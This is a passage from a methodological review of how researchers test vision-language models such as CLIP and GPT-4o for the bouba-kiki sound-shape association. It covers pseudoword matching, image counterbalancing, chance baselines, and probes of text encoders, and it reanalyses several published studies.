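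The correction can also lower scores when the prompt already contains the labels. On two tasks with only four or five labels, all of which appeared in the worked examples, it lowered Llama's scores from 83.8 to 78.0 and from 42.3 to 38.2. A question that offers "kitaki" and "bodubo" as options puts both names in the prompt, so the correction could lower scores there too. The method requires the probability of every token, but some commercial services return only the 20 most likely.

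A safer baseline is the word's own average score over equal numbers of round and jagged test images. Subtracting it removes *b*(*w*) without giving the model an unusual input. *D* needs no such correction, because *b*(*w*) has already cancelled. The correction matters only for tests that count which word ranks first.

### A procedure for matching

The following procedure puts these controls together.

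1. Generate every word that a template allows, using the same template for both classes. Assign the classes from human ratings of the sounds before looking at any model scores.
2. Tokenize each word inside the full prompt with the model's own tokenizer, since a preceding space or a capital letter can change the split.
3. Pair each jagged-type word with a round-type word that has the same number of tokens and letters.
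4. Match the frequency of the whole string and of its tokens, counted in the training captions or a similar public collection. Compare logarithms, because a difference between 10 and 100 occurrences probably matters more than one between 1,010 and 1,100.
5. Remove words that look or sound like real words, particularly words for things with a distinctive shape.
6. Keep some letters out of all fitting and tuning, and use them only for the final test.
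7. Use regression to adjust for the differences that remain.

For the fifth step, Alper and Averbuch-Elor provide a useful measure of spelling similarity, 1 − *d*/*m*, where *d* is the smallest number of single-letter changes that turn one word into the other and *m* is the length of the longer word. The result depends on the word list, since "donudo" has a similarity of 0.38 with "doughnut" but 0.67 with "donut". They multiply this score by CLIP's similarity between the real word and the pictures that Stable Diffusion generates for the pseudoword, because they wanted to find the real word behind a picture. A researcher who is selecting test words should leave out the CLIP factor, because otherwise the model's own associations would influence which words are in the test.

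The sixth step splits the words by whole letters because all 648 of Alper and Averbuch-Elor's words are built from the same 36 syllables. A random split would put almost every syllable on both sides, so a method that had only picked up a quirk of the syllable "xi" would pass the test.

For the regression, let *R*(*w*) be the word's score with the jagged image minus its score with the round one. Then fit

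*R*(*w*) = β₀ + β₁*J*(*w*) + β₂*n*(*w*) + β₃*f*(*w*) + β₄*r*(*w*) + error,

where *J* is 1 for jagged-type words and 0 for round-type words, *n* is the number of tokens, *f* is the log frequency and *r* is the similarity to the nearest real word. The coefficient β₁ estimates the average *D* for two words that differ in class but not in the other properties. Words that share a syllable are not independent, so the model should also include a term for each syllable. Regression cannot rescue a set in which the classes don't overlap. If every word with four tokens is jagged-type, the data cannot separate the effect of four tokens from the effect of class.

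As an example, we can look for a partner for "kitaki". The letter counts and spelling similarities below are real, and the other figures are invented.

| Property | kitaki | bodubo | modamo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Tokens | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Captions containing the string | 40 | 3 | 35 |
| Mean token frequency (log₁₀) | 5.1 | 5.9 | 5.2 |
| Similar real word | khaki (0.67) | bubo (0.67) | madam (0.67) |

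"Bodubo" is a flawed partner for "kitaki", though it seems a natural choice and is the same distance from a real word. It has an extra token and more common parts, and it resembles "bubo", a rounded swelling, so a positive *D* would have several possible explanations. "Modamo" is better on all three counts. It resembles "madam" and "kitaki" resembles "khaki", and neither real word suggests a shape. One good pair is weak evidence, so the same search has to succeed for dozens of words.

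### What the caption search can exclude

Matching does not show whether a model's training data included descriptions of the experiment. In the caption search mentioned earlier, Alper and Averbuch-Elor found only 12 mentions among the roughly two billion captions in the LAION-2B collection. They skipped captions flagged as adult content, looked for captions with both "kiki" and "bouba" anywhere in the text, and excluded those with the name Boubacar.

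None of the twelve specifies which name goes with which shape. Two have identical wording, which describes a jagged polygon and a rounded splotch and then poses the question of which is which. Others are only titles, such as "grooving: kiki and bouba minds". Alper and Averbuch-Elor compare the total with a finding that Stable Diffusion draws things poorly when they have fewer than 10,000 examples in this collection. They also gave Stable Diffusion prompts such as "a picture of the bouba-kiki effect", and none of the resulting pictures showed the effect coherently.

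This is good evidence that these models did not learn the answer from captions about the experiment. But the search covered only the text, and a picture with one of the twelve captions could show both shapes with their names printed underneath. The search would also have missed captions that contain only one of the names, or that mention "maluma" and "takete". The 10,000 figure is for drawing a recognisable object, and a small shift in similarity may need far fewer examples. No one can repeat the search for OpenAI's own CLIP models, because OpenAI has not released their training data, as Qu and Xie note.

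### The limits of matching

Each control makes the set smaller. Removing words with x from Alper and Averbuch-Elor's jagged class reduces it from 324 to 225. If a researcher then reserves k and s for the final test, 81 words contain neither letter and 36 have no consonants other than k and s. The other 108 combine k or s with other consonants, so they fit neither group. The 36 test words must still match round-type words on tokens, frequency and similarity to real words. White and Arase had a similar problem with real words. Even after adding thousands of words to an existing vocabulary, they had to accept words outside the intended frequency range for some sentence types. Longer templates would provide more pseudowords, but also more tokens per word and more ways for words to differ.

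A heavily matched set may also no longer represent its class. If the most jagged-sounding spellings are the rarest, matching on frequency removes them first, and a null result may then apply only to the remaining, less jagged-sounding words.

Matching pseudowords cannot separate the effects of spelling and sound when the only input is text. Alper and Averbuch-Elor acknowledge that their results do not distinguish between memorised links from letters to shapes and some deeper knowledge of the sounds behind the letters. Testing different spellings of the same sound, such as "kiki" and "keekee", would show whether an association depends on particular letters. But even if both spellings produced the same association, the model could have learned from text that they are pronounced alike.

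Phonetic transcription has the same weakness because it is also text. Jeong and colleagues found that models did better with speech than with text when judging whether constructed words suggested something big or small, but worse when judging whether they suggested something beautiful or ugly.

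## Presenting images and prompts and scoring the choices

Even with well-matched words, a test can give a misleading result. The model may respond to the colour of a picture, the side a shape is on or the wording of the prompt, and the wrong baseline can make a real association look like guessing.

### Matched images

Verhoef and colleagues used 17 pairs of round and jagged images. Nine pairs come from experiments with people, including Köhler's original drawings. For the other eight, a program places ten random points inside a circle and joins them twice, with straight lines for the jagged shape and smooth curves for the round one. Shahrasbi (2024) explains in *Exploring the Bouba-Kiki Effect* that the program joins the points in order of their angle around the centre, so the outline goes round once before it closes, and that the curve is a cubic spline, which bends smoothly through every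 point.

The two shapes therefore have nearly the same position, size and proportions, and the same line and background. If "kitaki" scores higher with one than with the other, the difference almost certainly comes from the outline. Random points also prevent researchers from picking, perhaps without noticing, shapes that suit their hypothesis. The curve bulges between the points, though, so it encloses a different area from the straight lines. Rescaling one shape to match the other's area would remove that difference.

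An image generator gives experimenters much less control over the pictures. When Alper and Averbuch-Elor gave their pseudowords to Stable Diffusion, the pictures could differ in colour, texture, background and subject. Suppose the picture for "bodubo" shows a bun on a plate and the picture for "kitaki" shows a metal tool. If "bodubo" scores higher with the bun, the cause could be the bun's roundness, but it could also be its brown colour, the plate or the fact that it is food. Averaging over many pictures removes such influences only if they are unrelated to the word's class, and they may well be related, because the word determined what the generator produced.

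Models trained mostly on realistic images may handle synthetic shapes such as line drawings poorly, as Verhoef and colleagues acknowledge. Real adjectives can test for this, because a model that matches "spiky" and "smooth" to the right drawings must detect how the drawings differ. A further test could give the same two outlines the surface of a cushion or a stone, which would make the images look more like photographs while keeping the pair matched.

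### Swapping positions and mirroring

Some tests put both shapes in one picture and have the model choose between them. A model that favours the left side will seem to favour whichever shape is there. Position counterbalancing cancels the effect of this preference by showing each pair in both left-right orders.

A researcher can produce the second order by swapping the shapes or mirroring the picture. Swapping moves each shape to the other side without changing its pixels. Mirroring flips the whole picture, so each shape changes sides and a spike that pointed right now points left. The table shows which preferences cancel when a researcher averages over both versions, or compares the model's choices for "bouba" and "kiki" on the same picture.

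| Preference | Swapping | Mirroring | Comparing both words |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the left or right side | Cancels | Cancels | Cancels |
| For shapes that point left or right | Remains | Cancels | Cancels |
| For round or jagged shapes | Remains | Remains | Cancels |

A model that always picks the round shape gets every "bouba" trial right and every "kiki" trial wrong, in either order and in either orientation, so detecting this bias requires testing both words. Counterbalancing is still necessary when comparing the words, because the choices of a model that always picks the left side can't show an association.

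Swapping is better than mirroring for diagnosis because if the answer changes after a swap, position must be the cause, whereas a change after mirroring could also come from the reversed shapes. Mirroring also reverses any printed letters. The most complete design uses four versions of each picture, with both orders in both orientations. Shahrasbi used both orders and added a border in the background colour, because CLIP's preprocessing would otherwise have squashed the wide pictures into a square.

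Lists of words in a prompt need the same treatment. Verhoef and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same prompt for every image, with the syllables to choose from in the same order, so a preference for certain positions in the list would look the same as a preference for certain syllables. Shuffling the list on each trial would separate the two.

### Varying the prompt

The sentence around the word can also affect the result, so Kouwenhoven and colleagues used ten templates. Five treat the pseudoword as a noun: "The label for this image is kitaki", "This is a kitaki", "A drawing of a kitaki", "This looks like a kitaki" and the word alone. The other five treat it as an adjective: "This drawing is kitaki", "This thing is kitaki", "This is very kitaki", "A kitaki object" and "A picture of a kitaki object".

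A noun usually names a kind of thing, while an adjective describes a property such as roundness, so a model might show the association only when the sentence uses "kitaki" as an adjective. The noun templates are also awkward for the real adjectives in the comparison, since "This is a spiky" is ungrammatical. Kouwenhoven and colleagues still report consistent results for the adjectives across prompts.

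The statistical model estimates the average effect across the ten prompts and how much the effect varies between them. This matters because ten prompts, two versions of CLIP and three sets of pseudowords give 60 combinations, and a few will probably look positive by luck. Some combinations exceeded chance, such as the ViT version with Nielsen and Rendall's words in "This drawing is kitaki". A researcher who had tried only that combination might have reported a bouba-kiki effect. A combination picked out in this way counts as evidence only if it works again with new words and images.

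Models that answer in sentences can be even more sensitive to the prompt. Kras (2025), in *Extending Cross-Modal Association Research*, tried several prompts on Molmo and Meta's Llama 3.2. One asked whether "this rounded shape" resembled the word "Bouba" more than "Kiki". Since the question already describes the shape, a model could answer without using the picture. Kras eventually asked the models to rate from 0 to 100 how well one word described one image.

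The thesis compares these prompts by how well they elicited the expected responses. Choosing a prompt on that basis favours a positive result. It would be safer to settle on a prompt before testing any pseudowords, choosing the one that works best for real adjectives.

### The baseline for the both-correct rule

Kouwenhoven and colleagues took the both-correct rule from the cross-cultural study by Ćwiek and colleagues. Under this rule, a pair of images counts as a success only if both get the expected type of word. They give 25% as the chance level when applying the rule in an experiment with Grad-CAM, a method that estimates which image regions raised a score. That figure is correct only for a model with no preference between the words.

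Suppose a model says "bouba" with probability *p* whatever it sees. It is right about the round image with probability *p* and right about the jagged image with probability 1 − *p*. If the two answers are independent, the probability of success is

*p*(1 − *p*).

This is 25% when *p* is 0.5, 9% when *p* is 0.9 and 1% when *p* is 0.99. A model that says "bouba" 90% of the time and succeeds on 18% of pairs has therefore done twice as well as its own baseline of 9%, although it scores below 25%.

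Using the overall share of "bouba" answers for *p* can also mislead, because the preference may differ between prompts or word pairs. The correct baseline is then the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over them, which equals

*p̄*(1 − *p̄*) − Var(*p*),

where *p̄* is the average of *p* and Var(*p*) is its variance. If a model says "bouba" 90% of the time with half the prompts and 10% of the time with the other half, *p̄* is 0.5 and the variance is 0.16. The baseline is 9%, even though the model seems perfectly balanced overall.

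Matched images lower the baseline further. The two shapes have the same points, so a model that responds to their layout will tend to give both shapes the same word. If the correlation between its two answers is *r*, the probability of success without any association is *p*(1 − *p*)(1 − *r*). When *p* and *r* are both 0.5, this is 12.5%.

Comparing the number of successes with the number of reversed pairs avoids having to estimate any of these quantities. In a reversed pair, the round image gets the jagged-type word and the jagged image gets the round-type word. If shape has no influence, successes and reversals are equally likely, however strongly the model prefers one word. For example, a model might give both images the same type of word in 80 out of 100 pairs, succeed in 17 and reverse 3. Its success rate is only 17%, but in 17 of the 20 pairs where the type changed, it changed in the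 human direction. The probability of at least that many by chance is about 0.1%, provided the pairs are independent.

The baseline also depends on the list of words. When Shahrasbi had the ViT version of CLIP choose from all 324 two-syllable words, it chose a fully round-type word for 24% of the curved images and a fully jagged-type word for 35% of the jagged ones. The thesis reports this as a reliable effect in the wrong direction. But half the words mix the two types, so only a quarter are fully round-type and a quarter fully jagged-type. A random choice would therefore be right 25% of the time for either kind of image, but the thesis's coefficients are consistent with a test against 50%. The reversal appears to come from counting mixed words as words of the opposite type.

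### Four models in 2024

Verhoef and colleagues tested CLIP, BLIP-2, ViLT and GPT-4o. ViLT is a small model that processes words and image patches together from the start, and it was trained on only about 4 million images, compared with 400 million for CLIP. For each image, the researchers first looked at which of the 36 single syllables each model ranked highest. GPT-4o does not provide scores for words supplied to it, so it generated its choice instead.

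CLIP and GPT-4o showed the human pattern. In CLIP, the odds that the chosen syllable began with a sonorant such as "m" were about one sixth as high for jagged images as for curved ones. This estimate is very uncertain because there were so few images, and the 95% credible interval for the ratio runs from about one fiftieth to just under one. Rounded vowels were also less common for jagged images. These effects were larger in GPT-4o. BLIP-2 mostly chose syllables such as "koo" whatever the shape, and ViLT had no clear preference.

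The effect in CLIP disappeared when the researchers analysed the probabilities of all 36 syllables. CLIP gave slightly higher probabilities to the expected combinations, but no difference was reliable. In ViLT, the only reliable interaction was tiny and opposite to the expected direction. BLIP-2 had a small general preference for rounded vowels, which is a lexical bias.

The models differed more on two-syllable words. CLIP's top choices still contained fewer round-type syllables for jagged images than for curved ones, but the difference was only just reliable. GPT-4o chose "nohmoh" most often, at about the same rate for both shapes (75% of jagged images and 76% of curved ones). This test included only 16 jagged images because OpenAI's safety system rejected one drawing as prohibited content.

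Because "nohmoh" and similar words left so little variation, Verhoef and colleagues tried a second method. They had GPT-4o choose once from a list of only round-type syllables and once from a list of only jagged-type syllables, then checked whether it assigned a higher probability to its choice when the list suited the image. They found no reliable difference. But this method can miss a real effect, because probabilities within a list depend on how its words compare with each other. If a round image made every round-type word equally more suitable, their relative probabilities would stay the same, and only a list containing both types could show the change.

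### Ten prompts and two versions of CLIP

In their first experiment, Kouwenhoven and colleagues focused on CLIP, which had seemed the most promising of the models with known designs. They took the highest-scoring word for each of the 34 images and applied the both-correct rule to each pair, using all ten prompts.

Both versions chose correctly for roughly 80% of pairs with real adjectives, but their average scores for pseudowords were mostly at chance. Kouwenhoven and colleagues point out that even 80% could count as low, because the drawings differ so clearly.

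They also measured the ratio of different words chosen to words available, and concluded that each version's choices were largely limited to a few words. The pseudoword sets had ratios between 0.33 and 0.79. The real adjectives, which CLIP matched well, had lower ratios, 0.28 for the ResNet version and 0.33 for the ViT version. A model could use just two words, one for every round image and one for every jagged image, and still match every image correctly. The ratio therefore doesn't measure whether the choice of word changes with the shape, which is what matters here.

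### Whether lexical bias could hide an association

A weak association could produce the null result that Kouwenhoven and colleagues report. For a given pair of words, let *β* be the model's preference for the round-type word, averaged over the two images, and let *D* be the interaction contrast. The preference is then *β* + *D*/2 for the round image and *β* − *D*/2 for the jagged one. The model gets both images right only if the first is positive and the second negative, which requires *β* to lie between −*D*/2 and *D*/2. If the bias is larger than that in either direction, the model chooses the same word for both images.

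Suppose *β* varies between word pairs, with a normal distribution whose mean is zero and whose standard deviation is twice *D*. The model will succeed on about 20% of pairs. This looks like guessing against a 25% baseline, even though every word pair has a positive *D* and there are no reversals. If *D* were zero, the model would never succeed, because it would give the same answer for both images.

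Long lists of words make the problem worse. When a model chooses among hundreds of words, it usually picks one it is strongly biased towards, and a small change in the image's shape may never be enough to make it pick a word of the other type.

The 2024 regression by Verhoef and colleagues answers this objection in principle, because it uses the scores of all words and gives each word its own baseline. It could detect a weak association spread across many words even if the top choice never changed, but no such association appeared for CLIP. However, the regression used raw probabilities, which give most of the weight to a few favoured words. Suppose a change of image multiplies the odds of two words by 1.22. A word with a probability of 30% rises by about 4 percentage points, but one with a probability of 0.3% rises by less than 0.1 points. Erratic changes in a few favoured words could therefore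 hide a consistent shift in hundreds of others.

Shahrasbi instead attributes a similar null result with Alper and Averbuch-Elor's 648 words to the number of words, which makes the average probability only 0.15% and so keeps the estimated effects close to zero. But small numbers alone would not hide an effect, because the uncertainty around them shrinks too. Repeating the regression on CLIP's similarities, or on the logarithms of the probabilities, would show whether the null result depends on the scale.

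The top choices in the thesis suggest that something may be hidden. Shahrasbi used a single prompt, "The label for this image is" followed by the word, and reports separate percentages for curved and jagged images. The last two columns are calculated from those percentages and the 17 image pairs. Some success rates are ranges because the percentages don't show which images were paired.

| Words and version of CLIP | Round-type word for curved images | Round-type word for jagged images | Both correct | *p̄*(1 − *p̄*) |
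|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives, ViT | 65% | 0% | 65% | 22% |
| Adjectives, ResNet | 59% | 0% | 59% | 21% |
| Bouba, maluma, kiki, takete, ViT | 100% | 94% | 6% | 3% |
| Alper and Averbuch-Elor's words, ViT | 65% | 18% | 47–65% | 24% |
| Alper and Averbuch-Elor's words, ResNet | 53% | 6% | 47–53% | 21% |

For the four classic words, the ViT version chose "bouba" or "maluma" for every image but one. With a bias this strong, the choices give almost no evidence for or against an association. With Alper and Averbuch-Elor's words, however, the choices depended on the image. The ViT version chose a round-type word for 11 of the 17 curved images and 3 of the 17 jagged ones, so successes outnumber reversals by eight. Even in the least favourable case, with 11 successes and 3 reversals, a result at least this good would occur by chance about 3% of the time. For the ResNet version the difference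 is also eight, and the corresponding probability is about 1%.

The thesis nevertheless counts these results as failures, because neither version chose a round-type word for reliably more than half of the curved images. By the same standard, both versions also fail with real adjectives such as "spiky" and "smooth". They chose jagged-type adjectives for every jagged image, but also for more than a third of the curved ones. The standard is therefore too strict for a failure to rule out an association for pseudowords.

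This result does not establish that CLIP has a general association, because it comes from one prompt and the thesis tested several other sets of words. Kouwenhoven and colleagues averaged over ten prompts and report results mostly at chance for the same words, so the effect may depend on the prompt's wording. But a lexical bias that ignores the image cannot make a model's choices follow the shape. Together, the two studies suggest an inconsistent association, and counts of successes and reversals for each prompt would show how inconsistent it is.

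### Models that answer in sentences

Loakman, Li and Lin (2024), in *With Ears to See and Eyes to Hear*, gave several open and commercial models the bouba-kiki test and a size test, in which people tend to match "mil" to small things and "mal" to large ones. The models' best agreement with the expected answers was higher for size than for shape, but a best result partly reflects luck when researchers try many models and settings. According to Kras, who reviews the study, agreement with people was low and variable overall, and some models did better when the prompt gave more context about the task. That context could help a model understand the question, but it could also suggest the expected answer. Loakman and colleagues also compared models' judgements of iconicity, the resemblance between a word's form and its meaning, with people's judgements, and found that models' understanding of iconicity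 depended heavily on their size.

Kras tested the 11-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 and the 7-billion-parameter version of Molmo, both released in autumn 2024. In the first experiment, Kras had the models rate how well each of four pseudowords ("mohloo", "lahmoo", "kuhtuh" and "taypay") fitted each of 34 images, and repeated the whole set ten times. Both models gave higher ratings to the round-sounding words regardless of the image.

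This bias does not affect the main comparison, because each word appeared with equal numbers of round and jagged images. Llama's average rating was 38.0 for the expected pairings and 38.1 for the others. Molmo's averages were 69.4 and 67.0, a difference that Kras reports as statistically significant (*p* = 0.017). Doubling each model's difference gives the interaction contrast, which is about 5 points out of 100 for Molmo and close to zero for Llama.

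The evidence for Molmo is weaker than its *p*-value suggests. The test treated all the ratings as independent, but ten ratings of "mohloo" with the same image are not ten separate pieces of evidence about round-sounding words. With only two words of each type, the difference could also have arisen because one of them resembles a real word. The expected pairings had the higher average in seven of Molmo's ten runs. If either result were equally likely in each run, seven or more would occur 17% of the time.

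In the second experiment, the models chose one word from a list of ten round-type words and, separately, one from a list of ten jagged-type words. Neither model was reliably more confident when the list suited the image. Because the two types never appeared in the same list, this experiment has the same flaw as the second test of GPT-4o, and its result is weak evidence either way.

Molmo can also mark a location in a picture, so in the third experiment Kras gave it pictures of a curved and a jagged shape side by side and asked it to point to the "lohmah" or the "teepuh". Kras used four words and nine pictures, each in two versions. Kras describes the second version as mirrored, but took the pictures from Shahrasbi's set, in which the shapes swap sides without being flipped, so it is unclear whether the shapes were also flipped here.

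Molmo pointed to the curved shape in 22 of 36 trials with round-type words (61%) and in 19 of 36 trials with jagged-type words (53%). The difference of 8 percentage points is in the same direction as in humans, but a rough 95% interval runs from −14 to 31 percentage points. The experiment was too small to distinguish a moderate association from none.

These results may not apply to the models of 2026. The audio test by Tsai and colleagues included the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash, which matched both words correctly, but that test relied on the famous pair. A comparable test with written pseudowords would need many new words of each type, with both types in every list of options and the options in random order. Each trial should also start a new conversation, so that the model cannot give the remaining word to the second image.

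## Examining the tokens and the text encoder

Researchers can examine a pseudoword at four stages of CLIP's text processing, from the token split to the final sentence embedding. They usually use a probe, a simple classifier or direction that tests whether a property can be read from the model's internal activations.

| Stage | What to measure | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Token split | Tokens shared with real words, and whether replacing one changes the score | Resemblance or shared tokens |
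| Input embeddings | The real words nearest to each token, and a sharp-round probe on the tokens' average | Whether single tokens already carry the association |
| Each layer | The same probe, fitted again at every layer | Whether the association appears only once the model combines tokens |
| Final embedding | The real words nearest to the pseudoword, and its position between "sharp" and "round" | The first step of a text-mediated association |

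### Letters inside tokens

A model receives tokens rather than letters, but a token's letters can be partly recovered from its embedding. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that token embeddings carry more information about spelling in larger models, and that the embeddings of RoBERTa and GPT-2 are enough to spell up to a third of the vocabulary.

In *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, Sato and Sasano (2026) trained a small network for each letter of the alphabet to decide from a token's embedding whether the token contains that letter. Long tokens contain more letters, so a network could do well by detecting length. They therefore matched the lengths of tokens with and without the letter, which lowered the accuracy for the language model GPT-J from 88.0% to 84.0%, where guessing gives 50%. For a small language model that they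 trained, accuracy with matched lengths was 66.7% overall, but 80.4% for tokens of up to three letters. Pseudowords usually break into short tokens, so their letters are probably among the easiest to recover.

A letter's position in a token also affects how easily a probe can identify it. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, trained probes to identify the first five letters of a token from its embedding. In three of the four language models they tested, the probe identified the first letter more than 80% of the time, and accuracy fell steadily for later letters. If CLIP's embeddings are similar, a "k" will be easier to identify at the start of a token than later in it.

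These results make it hard to interpret a probe trained to separate jagged-type from round-type pseudowords. The letters define the two classes, so a probe that detects letters will succeed whether or not the model links those letters to shapes.

Sato and Sasano also asked how models learn letters, and mentioned the bouba-kiki effect as one possible source. They replaced each token in the training text with its own fixed random string, so that "she" might become "wij" throughout. Sentences kept their structure, but words with similar spellings no longer had similar meanings. A model trained on this text scored 53.8% on the letter probe, compared with 66.7% for one trained on ordinary text. Links between form and meaning therefore help a model learn letters, but these links need not include sound symbolism. The replacement also destroyed word families such as "dream", "dreams" and "dreaming",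 and a model probably learns far more about spelling from these.

### Testing whether a probe only reads spelling

The simplest check is to shuffle the class labels among the words and retrain the probe. This matters because Alper and Averbuch-Elor's 648 pseudowords are fewer than the 1,024 numbers in each CLIP embedding. With fewer points than dimensions, a linear probe can nearly always separate the training words perfectly, however they are labelled. After shuffling, the probe will still score 100% on the training words but only about 50% on new ones, which shows that it has memorised the labels.

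Shuffling the labels cannot show whether a probe relies on spelling, because it removes any consistent link between spelling and label. Testing for this requires a control task, which has the same structure as the real task but arbitrary answers. The researcher could divide the twelve consonants into two arbitrary groups (such as p, d, k, m, s, l and t, b, g, h, n, x), generate words from each group using the same vowels, and train the probe to tell the two sets of words apart. If the probe reaches 99% accuracy on new words for the real division and 98% for arbitrary ones, nearly all of its success comes from letters, and the 99% is not evidence of a link to shape.

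Control tasks are also useful for a fixed direction. There are 924 ways to choose six consonants out of twelve, so a researcher can score words from every grouping and see where the real grouping ranks. This gives a more credible *p*-value than treating the pseudowords as independent. Alper and Averbuch-Elor report *p*-values below 10⁻²⁵ for their main scores, but all 648 words come from the same 36 syllables, so a few influential syllables could affect hundreds of words.

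A stricter test uses the letters reserved during matching. A probe that has learned just that "t" and "p" indicate "jagged-type" has no basis for classifying words whose only consonants are "k" and "s". Vowels need to be reserved too, because a probe that has learned "i" and "e" could otherwise classify these words without using the consonants.

A probe could succeed even on new letters by detecting how they are pronounced, since language models learn something about pronunciation from text. *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme* (2025) finds that the arrangement of vowels inside Llama 3.2 partly matches the standard phonetic chart, which is based on tongue position. A probe could, for example, generalise from "t" to "k" by detecting that both are voiceless (the vocal cords do not vibrate). In Alper and Averbuch-Elor's set, all the jagged-type consonants are voiceless and all the round-type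 ones are voiced.

Some sounds break this pattern. The supplement to their paper cites a study by McCormick and colleagues in which people associated /v/ and /z/ with sharpness, although both are voiced. A probe that detects voicing should group "zivizi" with the round-type words, and a probe that detects an association with shape should group it with the jagged-type words. *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models* (2026) takes a similar precaution in its rhyme test, using only rhyming pairs whose last three letters differ, such as "night" and "kite", so that a probe cannot find rhymes by comparing final letters.

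### Following the word through the layers

To find where the two classes separate, a researcher has to refit the sharp-round direction at each layer, because a direction in the final embedding may not mean the same thing in earlier layers. The choice of token position also matters, because each token in CLIP's text encoder can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. The last token of "kitaki" is therefore the first position that can combine the whole word. The final embedding comes from a marker at the end of the sentence.

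If the classes separate along this direction in the input embeddings, individual tokens carry the association. If they separate only in a later layer, the model must have combined tokens to produce it. Neither result on its own distinguishes text mediation from a link learned from captioned images, because captions could have shaped both the embeddings and the layers.

Hiraoka and Inui's layer-by-layer results show why the task matters. They had language models spell out tokens and probed the activations just before each letter. Accuracy dipped in the middle layers and then rose sharply, a little under halfway through the layers in Llama 3. In the highest layers, the probes identified letters at every position almost perfectly. But the models were about to output those letters, so the late layers may have been computing that output. CLIP's text encoder never spells anything, so there is no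 reason to expect the same rise there.

Jeong and colleagues looked at attention instead. They gave Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that accepts text and audio, a constructed word and two adjectives. They then measured the attention between each speech sound and each adjective, and calculated the expected adjective's share. An even split would be 0.5. For constructed words in phonetic transcription, the share averaged 0.523 and rose towards the late layers. Attention linked /p/ and /k/ to "sharp", and /m/ and /n/ to "round".

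This is a small effect, and the selection of trials may have produced some of it. Jeong and colleagues analysed attention only when the model answered correctly. If a model attends more to whichever adjective it is about to choose, the correct adjective's share of attention will exceed 0.5 on those trials even if speech sounds played no part in the choice. Including the wrong answers would remove this bias.

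### The geometric and phonetic scores

The most detailed measurements of CLIP's text side concern only its last stage. Alper and Averbuch-Elor took the final embedding of each pseudoword and measured its position between two lists of ten adjectives:

- sharp, spiky, angular, jagged, hard, edgy, pointed, prickly, rugged and uneven
- round, circular, soft, fat, chubby, curved, smooth, plush, plump and rotund

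They placed adjectives in the prompt "a 3D rendering of a sharp object" and pseudowords in "a 3D rendering of a kitaki shaped object". Let *e*(*w*) be the resulting embedding for a word *w*, rescaled to length 1. Adding up the embeddings of the jagged adjectives and subtracting those of the round ones gives a direction,

*g* = Σ *e*(jagged adjectives) − Σ *e*(round adjectives).

The geometric score of a pseudoword is its position along that direction:

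γ(*w*) = *e*(*w*) · *g* / ‖*g*‖.

The phonetic score reverses the procedure. It builds a direction from the pseudowords and uses it to score a real word *a*:

*p* = Σ *e*(jagged-type pseudowords) − Σ *e*(round-type pseudowords),

φ(*a*) = *e*(*a*) · *p* / ‖*p*‖.

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) summarises the results. For the geometric score, this is the probability that a random jagged-type pseudoword scores higher than a random round-type one, so chance is 0.5. CLIP's AUC was 0.77 for the geometric score and 0.98 for the phonetic score.

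The geometric result for CLIP uses no images, because both *e*(*w*) and *g* come from the text encoder. Training on captioned images may have shaped the embeddings, but an AUC of 0.77 shows only that CLIP places words like "kitaki" closer to adjectives like "sharp" than it places words like "bodubo". This is good evidence for the first step of a text-mediated association, but not for the whole association.

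The phonetic result is not a separate confirmation either. The difference in average geometric score between the two classes of pseudowords is *p* · *g* / (324‖*g*‖). The corresponding difference in phonetic score for the 20 adjectives is *p* · *g* / (10‖*p*‖). Both contain *p* · *g*, so they must have the same sign. The phonetic AUC can be much higher because the direction *p* averages over 648 words, whereas the geometric score classifies pseudowords one at a time.

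The adjectives' spelling could still have influenced the phonetic score. A rough check is to count the letters in each adjective that are on the jagged-type list and subtract the number on the round-type list. This gives "spiky" 4 and "round" −4, but it also gives "angular" −4 and "plush" 1. The AUC of this count is about 0.59, so the letters in the adjectives cannot account for an AUC of 0.98.

However, the rankings of other real words suggest that the direction mixes shape with spelling. Among some 5,500 nouns, CLIP's phonetic score placed "prefix", "task", "exit" and "peek" near the jagged end. These words don't refer to anything obviously jagged, but they contain many jagged-type letters. "Gumdrop" and "doughboy" were at the round end, and both their meaning and their spelling suggest roundness.

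The design of the pseudowords may also partly explain why the two types of letters separated so well. Alper and Averbuch-Elor ranked each letter by the average geometric score of the pseudowords whose first syllable contains it. Since no pseudoword mixes the types, "t" appears only with jagged-type consonants and with "e", "i" or "a". If vowels alone caused the effect, "t" would still get a high average. Comparisons within a type are safer because those letters appear with the same set of other letters, so the high roundness ranking of "l" within its type still counts against letter shape as the explanation. Mixed syllables like those in Nielsen and Rendall's set would separate the effects of consonants and vowels.

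### The famous pair and the prompt

The difference between the percentile ranks of "kiki" and "bouba" in CLIP is unstable. The table shows it for each prompt, next to the AUC for the full set. The word "shaped" followed the pseudoword in every prompt.

| Prompt | Geometric AUC, all pseudowords | "Kiki" minus "bouba", percentile points |
|---|---|---|
| a picture of a … object | 0.83 | 67 |
| this thing is … | 0.79 | 59 |
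| a 3D rendering of a … object | 0.77 | 52 |
| a … thing | 0.82 | 35 |
| a … object | 0.78 | 32 |
| an oil painting of a … object | 0.75 | 32 |
| the word alone | 0.77 | 18 |
| a … drawing | 0.84 | 17 |
| a … item | 0.75 | −35 |

Replacing "thing" with "item" in the prompt shifts the difference by 70 points and reverses the effect, though the two prompts have almost the same meaning. The prompt with "drawing" separates the full set best but gives nearly the smallest difference for the famous pair.

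### What a model can learn from text alone

The most informative comparison is in the supplement, where Alper and Averbuch-Elor repeated their measurements on four text encoders trained without images. All four had been adjusted so that sentences with similar meanings have similar embeddings.

| Model | Trained with images | Geometric AUC | Phonetic AUC | "Kiki" minus "bouba" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
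| CLIP | Yes | 0.77 | 0.98 | 52 |
| MPNet | No | 0.76 | 0.82 | 42 |
| DistilRoBERTa | No | 0.74 | 0.71 | 62 |
| MiniLM | No | 0.53 | 0.57 | 60 |
| ALBERT | No | 0.50 | 0.54 | 44 |

The two larger text-only encoders do about as well as CLIP on the geometric score. An AUC of this size therefore doesn't require images, so CLIP's 0.77 does not show that it learned anything from pictures. CLIP might have learned the pattern from the wording of captions, much as MPNet learned it from other text.

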